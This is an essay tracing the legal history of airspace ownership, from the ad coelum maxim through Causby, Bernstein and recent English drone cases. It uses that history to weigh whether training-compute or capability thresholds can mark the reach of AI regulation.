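# Limits on Airspace Ownership and Thresholds in AI Regulation: Can Compute or Capability Cutoffs Do What Height Limits Did?

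## The maxim, the aircraft problem and the question for AI law

The Latin legal maxim *cuius est solum, eius est usque ad coelum et ad inferos*, known as the ad coelum maxim, means roughly that whoever owns the soil owns everything up to the sky and down to the depths. English and American judges cited it for centuries in disputes over eaves, wires and mines, where it did little harm. Aircraft made it a problem, because if landowners owned all the air above their land, nobody else could lawfully fly through it. During the twentieth century, courts and legislatures limited the claim. Some asked how much height a landowner ordinarily uses, some fixed altitudes in feet, and some legislatures enacted a right to fly over private land.

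People who write laws for artificial intelligence face a similar problem. They want to impose duties on systems that could do serious damage and leave ordinary software alone. Many have chosen a number to mark the boundary, usually the amount of computation used to train a model, and sometimes its score on a capability test. Can such a number do for AI law what height limits did for airspace? The answer depends on what the height limits were for, which takes some legal history to explain.

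### From a marginal note to a rule of property

A medieval commentator wrote the maxim beside a passage in the Digest, the compilation of legal writing that the emperor Justinian issued in the sixth century. The Digest itself contains no such sentence. In the passage, the jurist Paulus discusses neighbours with a public road between them. He says that one neighbour can hold a right of way over the other's land, but not a right to run a beam or an overhanging roof across the road, because the sky above public ground ought to be free. The commentator's note on the words about the sky reads *Cujus est solum ejus debet esse usque ad coelum*, or "whoever has the soil, it ought to be his up to the sky". Accursius, a professor at Bologna, collected this note and a vast number of others in the *Glossa Ordinaria*, which he had completed by 1250.

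Nobody knows who wrote the note. In *Star Energy Weald Basin Limited and another v Bocardo SA* (2010), a UK Supreme Court case about oil wells drilled under an English estate, Lord Hope thought it could be Accursius's own or could just as easily be much older. He also noticed that the commentator started from the ground and extended the claim upwards, as if everyone already accepted that a landowner owned what lay beneath.

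How the phrase reached England is less certain. Abramovitch reports two stories in *Maxim "Cujus Est Solum Ejus Usque Ad Coelum" as Applied in Aviation*. In one, Edward I brought Accursius's eldest son to England in 1274, and the son lectured on Roman law at Oxford. In the other, English lawyers picked the phrase up from Jewish conveyancers. A contract made in Norwich on 2 December 1280 describes an owner's rights as running "from the depth of the earth to the height of the sky", and a Talmudic discussion of whether the sale of a house includes its well depends on almost the same words. Abramovitch prefers the Jewish origin because the Bologna commentators rarely used the maxim, while Jewish conveyancers used it constantly and for the same purpose as English lawyers later did. This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. Simoneau (2023), in *Airspace Ownership Controversies in the United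 States*, found modern writers still giving incompatible accounts, one of which credits an Italian jurist of the early fourteenth century. The completed *Glossa* is firmer evidence, since it provides a text of the maxim and a latest possible date for its origin.

The maxim's first recorded appearance in England is in the report of *Bury v Pope*, a case from the 1580s in which a neighbour complained that a new house blocked the light to his forty-year-old window, and lost. Someone, perhaps the reporter, added a version of the maxim at the end of the report and attributed it to the time of Edward I. No one has since identified the source he was referring to.

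Sir Edward Coke, an English judge whose treatises later lawyers took as authority, then put the maxim into his 1628 commentary on property law, but changed *debet esse* ("ought to be") to *est* ("is"). Abramovitch treats the change as important. It turned a remark about the use a landowner ought to have of the air into a statement that he already owned it, to infinity. Coke cited three older cases in support, but the maxim appears in none of them. One concerned six young goshawks roosting in a tenant's trees, another the theft of title deeds, and the last a bishop's herons.

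William Blackstone relied on Coke, and his *Commentaries* of the 1760s brought the maxim to many more readers on both sides of the Atlantic. He wrote that land has "an indefinite extent, upwards as well as downwards", and concluded that no one may put up a building that overhangs a neighbour's land. Abramowicz and Duffy (2024), in *Major Technological Questions*, point out that "indefinite" does not mean infinite, that rights reaching *to* the sky need not extend through it, and that for a classical Latin writer the *coelum* may have begun only a few hundred feet up. In the preceding chapter, Blackstone had also listed air among the things that people cannot own outright but may use while they occupy them. His text was therefore looser than the slogan lawyers took from it, and courts probably never enforced that slogan to its full height.

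### Liability without harm

The maxim would have been harmless to aviation on its own. The danger came from joining it to the law of trespass.

Trespass is an unjustified intrusion on land that someone else possesses. The person who sues need not prove damage, because the intrusion is itself the wrong. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), a legal study of drones by the audit agency of the US Congress, contrasts this with nuisance, where a neighbour suing over noise, smells or vibration must show substantial interference with the use of the land. The stricter trespass rule makes sense at ground level, because an owner who had to wait for damage could not stop a stranger from walking across the lawn every morning.

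Judges applied the maxim to very small intrusions. In 1874 an English court heard a case about a horse that put its head over a boundary and bit the horse next door. Lord Coleridge said this was perhaps a very small trespass, "but it is a trespass in law". The Iowa Supreme Court cited the maxim in 1902 when it held that reaching an arm across a property line was a trespass, as Simoneau recounts. Four years later New York's highest court considered a telephone company's wire strung 20 feet above a plot. The court reasoned that the space above land is real estate, like the land itself, so the company had put the owner out of possession of part of his property.

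In 1815 Lord Ellenborough heard a complaint about a barber's signboard that stuck out several inches over the plaintiff's garden. He reasoned that if the board was a trespass, a balloonist would be liable to the occupier of every field he crossed. He thought this absurd, and said the plaintiff should bring a different claim, which required proof of some inconvenience. Fifty years later, Lord Blackburn replied that he understood "the good sense of Lord Ellenborough's view, but not the legal reason for it". His reply was fair, because if the landowner owns the column of air and entering it is a wrong even when it does no harm, the balloonist is liable.

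While balloons were rare, this problem was theoretical. The Wright brothers did not face it because they made their first powered flights, in December 1903, over beach that nobody owned. But an aeroplane flying 100 miles over farms a quarter of a mile wide crosses 400 of them, and on a literal reading of the maxim that flight creates 400 claims, even if it causes no damage or disturbance. Most of those claims would bring very little in damages. The more serious worry was that a court can order a trespasser to stay out, so a single farmer could close a route.

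Some American lawyers of the period took the prospect seriously. Simoneau describes a US senator's 1919 bill to let property owners collect damages for aerial trespass, and a New Jersey judge who put a large sign on his roof warning aviators not to fly over. Another lawyer found the sign funny and included it in a collection of anecdotes. As late as 1946, the US Supreme Court said in *United States v. Causby* that private ownership of the air would expose every transcontinental flight to "countless trespass suits".

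In *Bernstein v Skyviews & General Ltd* (1977), an England and Wales High Court case about an aerial photograph of a country house, Mr Justice Griffiths observed that on a literal reading of the maxim, a satellite would commit a trespass every time it passed over a suburban garden. Such a satellite may be hundreds of kilometres up and circle the Earth in about an hour and a half, and the gardener cannot hear it or suffer any damage from it. On that reading it would still be a trespass, because the landowner's column of air has no upper limit and the claim does not require harm.

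Dropping either premise avoids the absurd result. If the column has a ceiling, the satellite is outside it. If the owner must show harm, the gardener has no claim. Twentieth-century law used both solutions. A ceiling settles in advance where the owner's rights stop, while a harm requirement allows disputes over flights at any height and makes the outcome depend on how the flight affected the people below.

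### How far should a law about AI reach?

Abramowicz and Duffy recount the aeroplane story partly with AI in mind. Litigants now ask judges to apply libel and copyright law to machines that nobody foresaw when that law developed, and Abramowicz and Duffy would have courts hold back unless the older law clearly covers the new technology. A legislature writing a new AI statute, by contrast, has no ancient maxim to narrow, but it must decide how far the statute should reach.

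Suppose a statute requires anyone who develops "AI" to test it before release, register it with an agency and report accidents. These duties would apply to the makers of spam filters and of the computer opponent in a phone chess game. On a broad definition, they would also apply to a shopkeeper with a spreadsheet trained to predict ice-cream sales from the weather. None of these systems threatens anybody, and the agency would spend its time on their paperwork. If the drafters then overcorrected by limiting the statute to chatbots, they would exempt the shopkeeper, but also the developer of a protein-design model that has no chat window and might help someone design a toxin.

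Legal theorists discuss this kind of difficulty in terms of rules and standards, usually with an example from road traffic. A legislature that wants fewer deaths on the motorway can order people to drive safely, or it can forbid them to exceed 70 miles an hour. The order to drive safely is a standard, because it leaves the driver, and later a court, to judge what is safe in each case. The 70-mile limit is a rule, because it settles in advance what is allowed and leaves the court to decide only how fast the car was going.

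Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis that later writers still start from, treats the choice largely as a question of whether to work out what the law requires before people act or afterwards. A rule costs more to write, because someone has to study speeds and crashes beforehand, while a standard costs more to follow and enforce, because each driver must guess what a court would think and each court must work it out again. Rules are therefore worth the expense where the same situation recurs often, as on a motorway, and standards are cheaper where cases are rare and unlike one another. This does not readily settle the question for AI. Few companies train the largest models, which favours a standard, but each of them wants to know its duties before it commits very large sums to a training run, which favours a rule.

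More importantly here, a speed limit uses speed as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for danger. The legislature wants to limit danger, but no roadside instrument can measure it, so the law regulates speed instead. A proxy is only as good as its connection to what it stands for, and that connection can weaken. For example, better brakes make driving at 70 safer than it used to be, and drivers who know where a camera is slow down just to pass it.

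Even a good proxy produces errors in both directions. A careful driver doing 75 on an empty, dry road at dawn breaks the law but endangers almost no one. The rule is over-inclusive here because it covers conduct that its purpose does not reach. It is also under-inclusive, missing conduct that its purpose does reach, because a driver doing 65 in thick fog obeys the limit and may well kill somebody. Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), a philosophical study of rule-following, argued that such errors come with having rules at all. A rule rests on a generalisation (fast driving is dangerous), and such generalisations have exceptions. If the police officer at the roadside could set the limit aside whenever it failed to serve safety, the driver would in effect be back under "drive safely". In Schauer's account, a rule is a rule only if people are willing to apply it even where it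 gives the wrong result. People accept the wrong results because they want to know in advance what is allowed, or because they do not trust the officer's judgment.

Kaplow would attribute much of the misfit to simplicity, and a rule need not be simple. France lowers its motorway limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour in the rain, which removes some of the error and adds little burden for drivers. Drafters could also add conditions for fog, tyres and the driver's age. Each refinement brings the rule closer to its purpose but makes it harder to write, remember and enforce, until at some point the drafters would have done better to say "drive safely". Kaplow shows that the amount of error is partly a matter of choice, but I think most readers of both would agree that Schauer's point survives, because no finite list of refinements covers every case.

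In AI law, the counterpart of the speedometer reading is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Engineers count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers held in the format computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. FLOP/s, which means operations per second, measures how fast a chip works.

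For the language models behind chatbots there is a handy estimate. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, by running it over a huge quantity of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the parameters. Hence:

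training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 475 years to do this, and 10,000 such chips would need about 17 days. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, which is much of its appeal to a legislator, but it does not directly measure what the finished model will be able to do.

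A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. Evaluators might ask it laboratory troubleshooting questions and compare its answers with those of trained virologists, or give it tools and see whether it can break into a simulated computer network. The result depends partly on the evaluators' effort, because better prompts, more attempts or extra software can bring out abilities that a first round missed. A model's failure is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than a success is that it has one. An evaluation comes closer than a FLOP count to measuring what the law is meant to control, but it costs more, needs expert judgment and can't be done in full until the model exists.

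Much of the debate concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. The term is relative, so an unchanged model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. A figure in a statute, however, stays the same until someone amends it.

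## The ordinary-use test

The ordinary-use test gives landowners as much of the air above them as the ordinary use and enjoyment of their land requires. A court decides how much that is when somebody sues, so the test contains no figure that could go out of date. The owner of a bungalow needs room for the roof, the chimney and perhaps a tall tree. The owner of an office block needs much more, but neither needs the air at 10,000 feet.

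Some judges use the ordinary-use test to decide how high the owner's airspace extends, and others use it to decide whether an intrusion harmed the owner by interfering with the use of the land. The two readings can lead to different results for a quiet drone crossing an empty paddock at 40 feet. If the owner's airspace extends above that height, the drone is trespassing under the first reading even though nobody notices it, but not under the second, because it doesn't interfere with anything. Several of the leading judgments fit either reading.

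### From Hinman to Causby

An early American version of the test comes from *Hinman v. Pacific Air Transport* (1936), a Ninth Circuit appeal over 72½ acres in Burbank, California. The owners said that two airlines had flown across their land daily since 1929, always below 100 feet, and at between 5 and 45 feet near the southern boundary. They claimed only the air up to the height they might reasonably expect to use, then or later, which they put at no less than 150 feet. They wanted an injunction and $90,000 from each airline, equal to five years' rent at the $1,500 a month they thought the flight paths were worth.

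The court first rejected the ad coelum maxim. It "never was the law", the judges wrote, only a figurative way of saying that an owner has the full use of the land and of whatever air goes with it. They added that the sky has no definite location, since it recedes as one approaches it. They then rejected the more modest claim as well, holding that a landowner owns as much of the space above him as he uses, and only for as long as he uses it. Later courts still quote this holding. LexPlug's *Hinman v. Pacific Air Transport*, a case summary for law students, states the resulting rule that a flight is not a trespass unless it does actual and substantial injury to the owner's possession or use of the land. The Burbank owners had complained mainly of the intrusion itself. They lost without a trial, even though they alleged that aircraft flew as low as five feet above the ground.

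Ten years later, in *United States v. Causby* (1946), the US Supreme Court ruled for a family with a much smaller property. The Causbys had 2.8 acres outside Greensboro, North Carolina, with a house, a barn and some chicken sheds. A runway ended about 2,200 feet from the barn. From May 1942 the army and navy used the airport, and their approach path crossed the farm at 83 feet, 67 feet above the house and 18 feet above the tallest tree. Depending on the wind, pilots took off over the farm only about 4 per cent of the time and landed over it about 7 per cent of the time, but they came in large numbers and close together. Four-engined bombers blew old leaves off the trees, and at night their lights lit up the whole place. Terrified chickens flew into the walls and died, six to ten on the worst days and about 150 in all. The Causbys lost sleep, became nervous and gave up the chicken business.

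The Causbys argued that the government had taken their property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. They did not sue for trespass because the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the federal government, could take a case based on a contract or on the Constitution but not an ordinary claim for a civil wrong. The court accepted their argument, held that the government had acquired an easement (a right to use someone else's land for a particular purpose), and awarded $2,000.

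On appeal, the government argued mainly that the bombers were on a public highway, because Congress had by statute opened the navigable airspace to the public and the aviation authority had approved the glide path. It added that the Causbys could not own air in which they had never built anything. Justice William O. Douglas, writing for five of the seven justices who took part, agreed that the navigable airspace was a public highway and said the maxim "has no place in the modern world". But Congress had opened only the air above the minimum safe altitudes, which were all far higher than 83 feet, and the approved glide path did not count as a minimum safe altitude.

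Much of Douglas's reasoning grew out of the government's concession at the hearing that flights which made the land uninhabitable would amount to a taking. He saw no real difference between destroying all the use of a property and destroying a large part of it. A glide path, he wrote, might turn a valuable factory site into grazing land, and the owner would still have lost something. He also argued, more generally, that owners must control the "immediate reaches" of the air above them, or nobody could put up a building, plant a tree or run a fence. If the government had built an elevated railway across the farm at 83 feet with its supports on the neighbours' land, everyone would have called that a partial taking, and Douglas thought the stream of bombers was much the same.

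Douglas cited *Hinman* in support but went further. The Ninth Circuit had given owners the space they were using, while Douglas gave them at least as much as they *can* occupy or use. He said it did not matter that the Causbys had put nothing in that space.

The US Supreme Court declined to say how far up the immediate reaches go. It held that flights over private land are a taking only when they are low and frequent enough to be "a direct and immediate interference" with the land's use. It said it did not have to settle the limits in this case, and it was right, since aircraft 18 feet above a tree are inside any boundary a court might plausibly draw. But it sent the case back because the Court of Claims had not described what the government had acquired: how high, how often and with what kind of aircraft it could fly, and for how long. The Court of Claims therefore had to set specific heights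 for one farm, which the Supreme Court had declined to do for the country. *Causby v. United States* (1948) settled on a right to fly between 83 and 365 feet, the upper figure being 300 feet above the tallest tree.

Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by Justice Harold Burton. Black thought the Causbys had proved noise and glare, which might support a claim for nuisance or negligence but did not amount to taking possession of their property, any more than noisy cars take possession of the houses beside a road. He worried more about who would set the rules as aviation expanded, and he wanted to leave that to Congress. He thought judges lacked "the techniques or the personnel" to gather the necessary facts, and that a constitutional ruling would hinder better arrangements that experts might devise and Congress might adopt.

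Black was partly right on the constitutional point. Douglas reserved the question of what would happen if the authority simply declared 83 feet a safe altitude, so Congress could not be sure that redefining the highway would end the landowners' claims. But the ruling made the government pay for low flights and did not forbid them, and $2,000 was hardly an obstacle to air power. Black's comparison with the road is harder to answer. Douglas distinguished an earlier case, in which people living beside a railway had recovered nothing for its noise and smoke, because these aircraft passed directly over the land. Although the maxim had been rejected, the claim therefore still depended on whose land the aircraft crossed. A family just outside the flight path, listening to the same bombers, would apparently have had no such claim.

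### A photograph of Coppings Farm

The leading English case arose from an aerial photograph. Skyviews, a company that photographed houses from the air and offered the pictures to their owners, took one of Coppings Farm, Lord Bernstein's country home in Kent. He considered this a gross invasion of his privacy and demanded the prints and the negative. The managing director later said he would have destroyed them and promised not to come back if he had known of the request. But an 18-year-old secretary had answered the letter and offered to sell Lord Bernstein the negative for £15.

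Lord Bernstein sued for trespass and invasion of privacy, and the parties first disputed where the aeroplane had been. Skyviews said it was at about 630 feet and 30 metres outside the boundary. Lord Bernstein said it was at around 1,000 feet and 30 feet inside, based on a helicopter flight in which he had sent a photographer to recreate the picture. The pilot was not available to give evidence. Mr Justice Griffiths, in the England and Wales High Court, found that the aircraft had probably crossed the land at some point and described its height only as "many hundreds of feet".

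Griffiths thought the law had to balance an owner's right to enjoy his land against the public's right to benefit from what science could now do in the air. He therefore gave the owner rights only up to the height "necessary for the ordinary use and enjoyment" of the land and its buildings. Above that height the owner has no more right to the air than anybody else. This is the ceiling form of the test. Griffiths did the balancing when he made the rule, and did not invite later judges to weigh the social value of each flight against the annoyance it caused. But he called his balance the best "in our present society", which leaves some room for a later court to strike a different one.

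Nobody claimed that the aeroplane had interfered with anything Lord Bernstein did, or might want to do, on his farm. His complaint was about the photograph, and Griffiths held that taking a photograph, which is lawful, cannot turn a lawful flight into a trespass. Winning would have helped Lord Bernstein little anyway, since Skyviews could have taken practically the same picture from just outside the boundary. Griffiths added that constant surveillance from the air, with somebody photographing a person's every activity, might well be a nuisance. He thought the law could deal with that without extending landowners' rights in the airspace.

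### How much harm makes a trespass?

American trespass law took its modern form from *Causby*, although *Causby* was not a trespass case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, publishes "restatements" that summarise what courts have decided. They are not law, but courts often follow them. Section 159 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) begins with the ordinary rule that a person can trespass above the ground as well as on it, and then makes an exception for aircraft. A flight over someone's land is a trespass if, and only if:

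- it enters the immediate reaches of the air space next to the land; and
- it interferes substantially with the other person's use and enjoyment of the land.

The owner has to prove both parts. The first sets a ceiling, though the Restatement gives only some guide heights for it in its commentary. The second requires harm, so a quiet flight may not be a trespass even if it passes through air that everyone agrees is the owner's.

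Drones have made this exception controversial, and GAO collected the arguments in its study for Congress. Drone companies favour section 159 because federal law classes drones as aircraft and because an owner will struggle to show that a small, quiet machine caused substantial interference. Their opponents want the ordinary trespass rule, under which entry alone is enough. D. Joe Willis, one of the commissioners who draft model laws for the American states, argued that section 159 misreads *Causby*. He pointed out that the Constitution requires serious harm before the government must pay for a taking, but trespass has never required any harm. Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo, writing in 2015, said the harm requirement confuses trespass with nuisance and nearly eliminates the claim for aerial trespass. Henry Smith, a Harvard professor then working on a new restatement of property law, argued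 that the law had to make room for airliners because they need unbroken routes across thousands of properties, whereas a drone can go round a garden and can also hover over it.

GAO also noted that section 159 of the Restatement requires substantial interference and cites *Causby* as the source, but the Supreme Court's test in that case was "direct and immediate" interference. The word "substantial" appears in the opinion only in a quotation from an older case about flooding. Someone who briefly can't use a garden because a drone is hovering over it could perhaps meet the Court's test but not the Restatement's.

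The critics are right that a test for takings is an awkward test for trespass, because the government takes property through repeated flights, while a single unwelcome entry has always been enough for a trespass. Their history is less convincing, because harm was part of the American law of overflight almost from the beginning. A model statute of 1922, adopted by many states, in substance excused flights high enough not to interfere unreasonably with the land below, and the Institute's first restatement did the same in 1934. *Hinman*, a trespass case, required actual injury ten years before *Causby*. Lawyers deliberately made harm part of the law to keep the routes open.

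Dropping the requirement for drones also wouldn't make the law as simple as the requirement's opponents hope. If entry alone is a trespass, liability depends on where the immediate reaches end, which *Causby* did not decide. I think Smith's argument still holds, since it explains why drones might need a different boundary, but someone would still have to decide where that boundary is.

### Signs, cranes and an extractor fan

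English courts never applied the test to objects fixed to the ground or to a neighbouring building. With those, any entry is a trespass.

The usual authority is *Kelsen v Imperial Tobacco Co* (1957), in which a tobacconist fell out with his supplier over an advertising sign. The sign was about 20 feet long and hung on the wall of the building next door, above the flat roof of his one-storey shop. At its furthest point it stuck out 8 inches. The tobacconist had known about it for years and once said that it could stay, but after another quarrel he told the company to take it down. Mr Justice McNair held that it was a trespass and ordered its removal, though he accepted that the injury was small. (An online summary of *Bernstein* gives the projection as 8 feet. That must be a slip, because the judge in the High Court's *MBR Acres Ltd -v- Curtin* (2025), a drone case that comes up below, also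 put it at about 8 inches.)

The jib of a tower crane high over a warehouse is less likely to get in somebody's way than a sign just above a roof, and in 1987 a developer south of Tower Bridge relied on this. The jibs of its cranes had to swing freely when nobody was working them, or a high wind might bring the cranes down, and they swung over three neighbouring properties. The developer argued from *Bernstein* that the jibs were too high to interfere with any ordinary use of the land below and so could not be trespassing. According to the Estates Gazette's report of *Anchor Brewhouse Developments Ltd v Berkley House (Docklands Developments) Ltd*, Mr Justice Scott accepted that the jibs interfered with no ordinary use but still granted the neighbours injunctions. He said that people who build something that overhangs the land next door take possession of air that belongs to their neighbour,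 and that whether this is a trespass "does not depend upon any balancing of rights". He confined the balancing in *Bernstein* to aircraft.

He gave two reasons that bear on the ordinary-use test. The first was that the law of trespass ought to provide certainty, which might be impossible for aircraft but was easy to achieve for signs and cranes. The second was that even when a jib does no physical harm, the owner loses the power to refuse permission or to charge for it. The developer plainly knew this, because it had already obtained a licence from another neighbour, a building society. One of the claimants was also likely to need its own crane soon, which would inevitably have swung over the developer's site.

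The two approaches conflicted in the High Court case *Laiqat v Majid & Ors* (2005). The owners of a takeaway in Bradford had installed an extractor fan that stuck out 750 millimetres over the neighbouring yard, about 4.5 metres up. The trial judge in effect applied the ordinary-use test. He thought the fan was unattractive but too high to interfere with any normal activity in the garden, and found no trespass. Mr Justice Silber reversed him on appeal. He reasoned that courts had not considered normal activity in any of the earlier cases about structures, and that if a crane jib far overhead was a trespass, a fan a few metres up was almost certainly one too.

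The main justification for treating a crane's jib much more strictly than an aeroplane at the same height is the number of landowners involved. A builder has a handful of neighbours, knows who they are and can negotiate with them before work begins, whereas a pilot flying between two cities crosses the land of hundreds of strangers and is over each property for only seconds. A strict rule makes the builder pay for a licence, but it would make the pilot's journey impossible. Drones don't fit either description well, since an operator may fly one over many gardens or hover over a single garden all afternoon.

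### Two English drone cases

The first of these cases concerned an abandoned seminary at Upholland, in the north-west of England. The building was collapsing, and photographs of its ruins on social media attracted people who climbed on the roof and camped inside. The owner was spending about £260,000 a year on security. People also flew drones over the site to film it, and at least one drone came down inside the grounds. In the High Court's *Anglo International Upholland Ltd v Wainwright & Persons Unknown* (2023), Judge Bird banned the drone flights until a further hearing.

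A British statute protects flights at a reasonable height from trespass claims. The judge accepted that it applied to drones but gave two alternative reasons why it did not protect these pilots. First, the owner was complaining about the filming rather than the flight itself, because the footage helped people find new ways into the building and could lead to someone's death. Second, even if that reason failed, a flight low enough to get such footage was not at a "reasonable" height and was therefore a trespass.

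Neither reason is easy to square with *Bernstein*. Unless the flight was a trespass, it is unclear what legal wrong the injunction was meant to prevent. But if it was a trespass, the pilot's purpose decided whether the height was reasonable, and a drone surveying the roof for an insurer could lawfully fly at a height where a trespasser's drone could not. The judgment does not record the drone's height, and the judge did not ask how much of the air the owner needed to use the land. The ruling is also short, and it concerns a temporary order made with nobody present to argue the other side. The danger was real, and the judge's wish to stop the filming is understandable, but the case is weak authority on who owns the air.

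Mr Justice Nicklin had much more to consider in the High Court's *MBR Acres Limited and others -v- John Curtin* (2025). MBR Acres bred dogs at Wyton for laboratory research, and protesters camped at the gates. One of them, John Curtin, flew a drone weighing 249 grams over the site on 21 June 2022 to see what the workers were doing and where the dogs were going. He said he flew it at about 50 metres, a height he preferred because he hoped nobody would notice it. The company had no other evidence of the height.

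The High Court held that this was not a trespass. A building 50 metres tall would have 15 or 16 storeys, and a small drone passing briefly at that height "plainly" did not interfere with the ordinary use of the land. It was not even clear that anyone on the ground could have seen it. Nicklin said there would have been no claim if the drone had not carried a camera, and that the company was using the law of trespass to stop people filming, which that law does not prohibit. Protesters could get much the same pictures by flying higher, keeping just outside the boundary or standing at the fence. He said someone under surveillance by drone might have a remedy in nuisance, harassment or misuse of private information, though such claims might not be straightforward. The company had relied on trespass alone against the unknown pilots. Nicklin was deliberately stricter than Griffiths, who had seemed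 to leave an opening for a claim where somebody takes a photograph for a criminal purpose. In Nicklin's view, a photographer standing on the land next door does not enter the owner's land, whatever the photographer's intentions.

The company also wanted an order banning everyone else from flying drones below 100 metres. Its witnesses described much lower flights, including one about 3 feet above the ground to read the details on the dogs' travel boxes. Flights like that would surely have met any version of the test. But the witnesses could not connect them to Curtin, and the judge found no reliable evidence of how high any of the unknown pilots had flown. He had raised the need for an expert at an earlier hearing, but the company had not produced one, and the claim failed.

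On the purpose of a flight, *MBR Acres* seems to me clearly the better decision. It came after a full trial, with a long judgment, and it follows *Bernstein*. But it did not settle what the test is. Nicklin asked whether the drone had flown at a height that *could* interfere with ordinary use, which sounds like a height limit. He then asked whether a drone of that size, there for a short time, *did* interfere. Size and duration matter only if the test is about the effect of the particular flight. The aviation lawyer Simon Phippard argues in *Trespass by aircraft* that if a flight is a trespass only when it affects the people below, the statute that protects harmless flights at a reasonable height has nothing to protect. He thinks Parliament must have imagined a band of air that the owner possesses but is not using, and neither drone case establishes whether such a band exists.

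### Close fit, late answers

The test's great merit is that it protects what landowners care about. Under it, the Causbys won compensation for a ruined business, but Lord Bernstein could not claim control over aerial views of his property. The test needed no amendment when satellites appeared, and very little when drones did. It also adjusts the protected height to the building, whereas a fixed height would give a bungalow too much airspace or an office block too little.

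This test leaves people unsure of their rights. English courts have found that a small drone passing briefly at 50 metres was lawful over one site, as was an aeroplane at many hundreds of feet over another. Those rulings don't settle whether a flight at 20 metres would be lawful, or one at 50 metres by a machine ten times the size. The law firm Osborne Clarke's commentary, *English High Court recent rulings consider landowners' rights to an injunction* (2025), found clues in the two drone cases but no certainty.

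The test is uncertain partly because the cases differ on what counts as use. *Hinman* protected only the space an owner was using at the time. *Causby* included space the owner could use, and Griffiths mentioned uses to which Lord Bernstein might wish to put his land. A farmer with a flat field might be able to get permission for a ten-storey grain silo. If only current use counts, a drone may cross the field at 60 feet until the silo goes up. If possible uses count too, the farmer may already own that air, and a drone pilot would need to know what the planning authority was likely to allow.

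The other problem is that the test depends on height, which is hard to prove. In *Bernstein* the parties disagreed by nearly 400 feet, in *Anglo International* nobody recorded a height, and in *MBR Acres* most of the claim failed for lack of evidence of height. Owners on the ground cannot easily measure it. The pilot usually can, as Curtin could from his controls, but has little reason to volunteer it.

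None of this mattered much while disputes were rare. Phippard finds no English trespass case about low-flying aircraft between *Bernstein* and the drone cases, a gap of more than forty years. On Kaplow's account of rules and standards, a standard would be cheaper than a rule when courts need it so seldom. But the High Court heard that security staff at Wyton logged at least 184 drone flights over a single site in five months.

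## Fixed heights as a boundary

Frequent drone flights make a fixed height look attractive. If the boundary were 200 feet, neither the landowner nor the pilot would have to guess what a judge might call ordinary use. American courts have used heights in feet since the 1920s, but they took most of them from flight rules. The people who wrote those rules were trying to prevent accidents and had not asked how much airspace a landowner needs.

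### Borrowed numbers

As far as GAO could tell, the first American lawsuit over trespass by airplane was *Johnson v. Curtiss Northwest Airplane Co.*, which a Minnesota trial court decided in 1923. A state statute set a minimum flight altitude of 2,000 feet where the landowner lived, and the judge adopted that figure as the boundary and forbade planes to fly lower. He accepted that air belongs with the land so far as it directly affects the land's comfort and enjoyment, but he called ownership at 2,000 feet "only a legal fiction, devoid of substantial merit" (quoted in Skorup 2020, *Drone Technology, Airspace Design, and Aerial Law in States and Cities*).

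That reasoning does not lead to 2,000 feet in particular. The Eiffel Tower, then the tallest structure in the world, was about half that height. The judge needed a figure and used the one the legislature had already set for pilots.

Massachusetts's highest court used a borrowed number more cautiously in *Harry Worcester Smith & another vs. New England Aircraft Company, Incorporated* (1930). The owners of a 270-acre country estate objected to aircraft from the neighboring airfield crossing their land at 100 to 1,000 feet. They claimed the air they were using or might one day use, and did not rely on the ad coelum maxim. To show how high that use could reach, they listed the Eiffel Tower and several New York office buildings of 600 to 800 feet.

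State law and federal rules both set a minimum flying height of 500 feet over country like this. The judges upheld the 500-foot rule even though they assumed that the owners' property extended to "all reasonable heights". They compared it to other laws that limit what owners can do or object to, such as caps on the height of buildings and statutes that make neighbours put up with railway smoke. They pointed out that the rule applied only to pilots, so if the owners wanted to build a 600-foot tower, aircraft would have to go round it.

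The court treated take-offs and landings differently. Aircraft using the airfield crossed the owners' woods at heights as low as 100 feet, and the 500-foot minimum did not apply during take-off and landing. The judges read that exception as protecting the pilot from prosecution, not as giving him a right to fly through the landowner's airspace. They held that the low flights were trespasses, because trees often grow taller than 100 feet and the owners had begun planting Norway pine and spruce. But they refused an injunction, since the flights had done no damage and nobody was making valuable use of the woods. They left open whether a legislature could authorise flights below 500 feet.

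Four months later, Judge George Hahn of the federal district court in northern Ohio made 500 feet an enforceable boundary in *Swetland v. Curtiss Airports Corporation* (1930). The Swetland family had a 135-acre estate outside Cleveland, and an aviation company was building an airport and flying school across the road. Hahn thought the Department of Commerce, which then regulated aviation, should choose the height, because the choice required knowing conditions across the country and what aircraft could safely do, and because the department could revise its figure as aviation developed.

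With both sides' agreement, he also visited airports and watched aircraft fly over, rather than relying only on the department's word. He concluded that if he had to say how far up the Swetlands could effectively possess their air, he would start at 500 feet, and might go higher once the airport was busy. The Swetlands had offered no evidence that 600 feet would be better. He prohibited the company from flying over any part of their land below 500 feet, even when taking off or landing.

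Time's *Sky the Limit?*, a news report written while the company was preparing its appeal, singled out the ruling as important to airport operators. It mattered to them because few airports own enough land beyond their runways to cover the part of a landing approach below 500 feet. The glide path that the authorities later approved for the airport in *Causby* fell one foot for every 30 feet of distance. At that angle, a landing aircraft drops below 500 feet when it is still 15,000 feet, or nearly three miles, from where the path meets the ground. Hahn accepted that until aircraft could climb faster, airports would have to buy bigger fields or get their neighbours' consent.

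On appeal, in *Swetland v. Curtiss Airports Corporation* (1932), the Sixth Circuit declined to fix one height for every property. It gave owners control of the lower air that they could reasonably expect to use, and let them object to higher flights only if these interfered unreasonably with the land. It then found that the airport was a nuisance in that location and stopped it from operating, a better result for the Swetlands than they had won under the lower court's fixed height.

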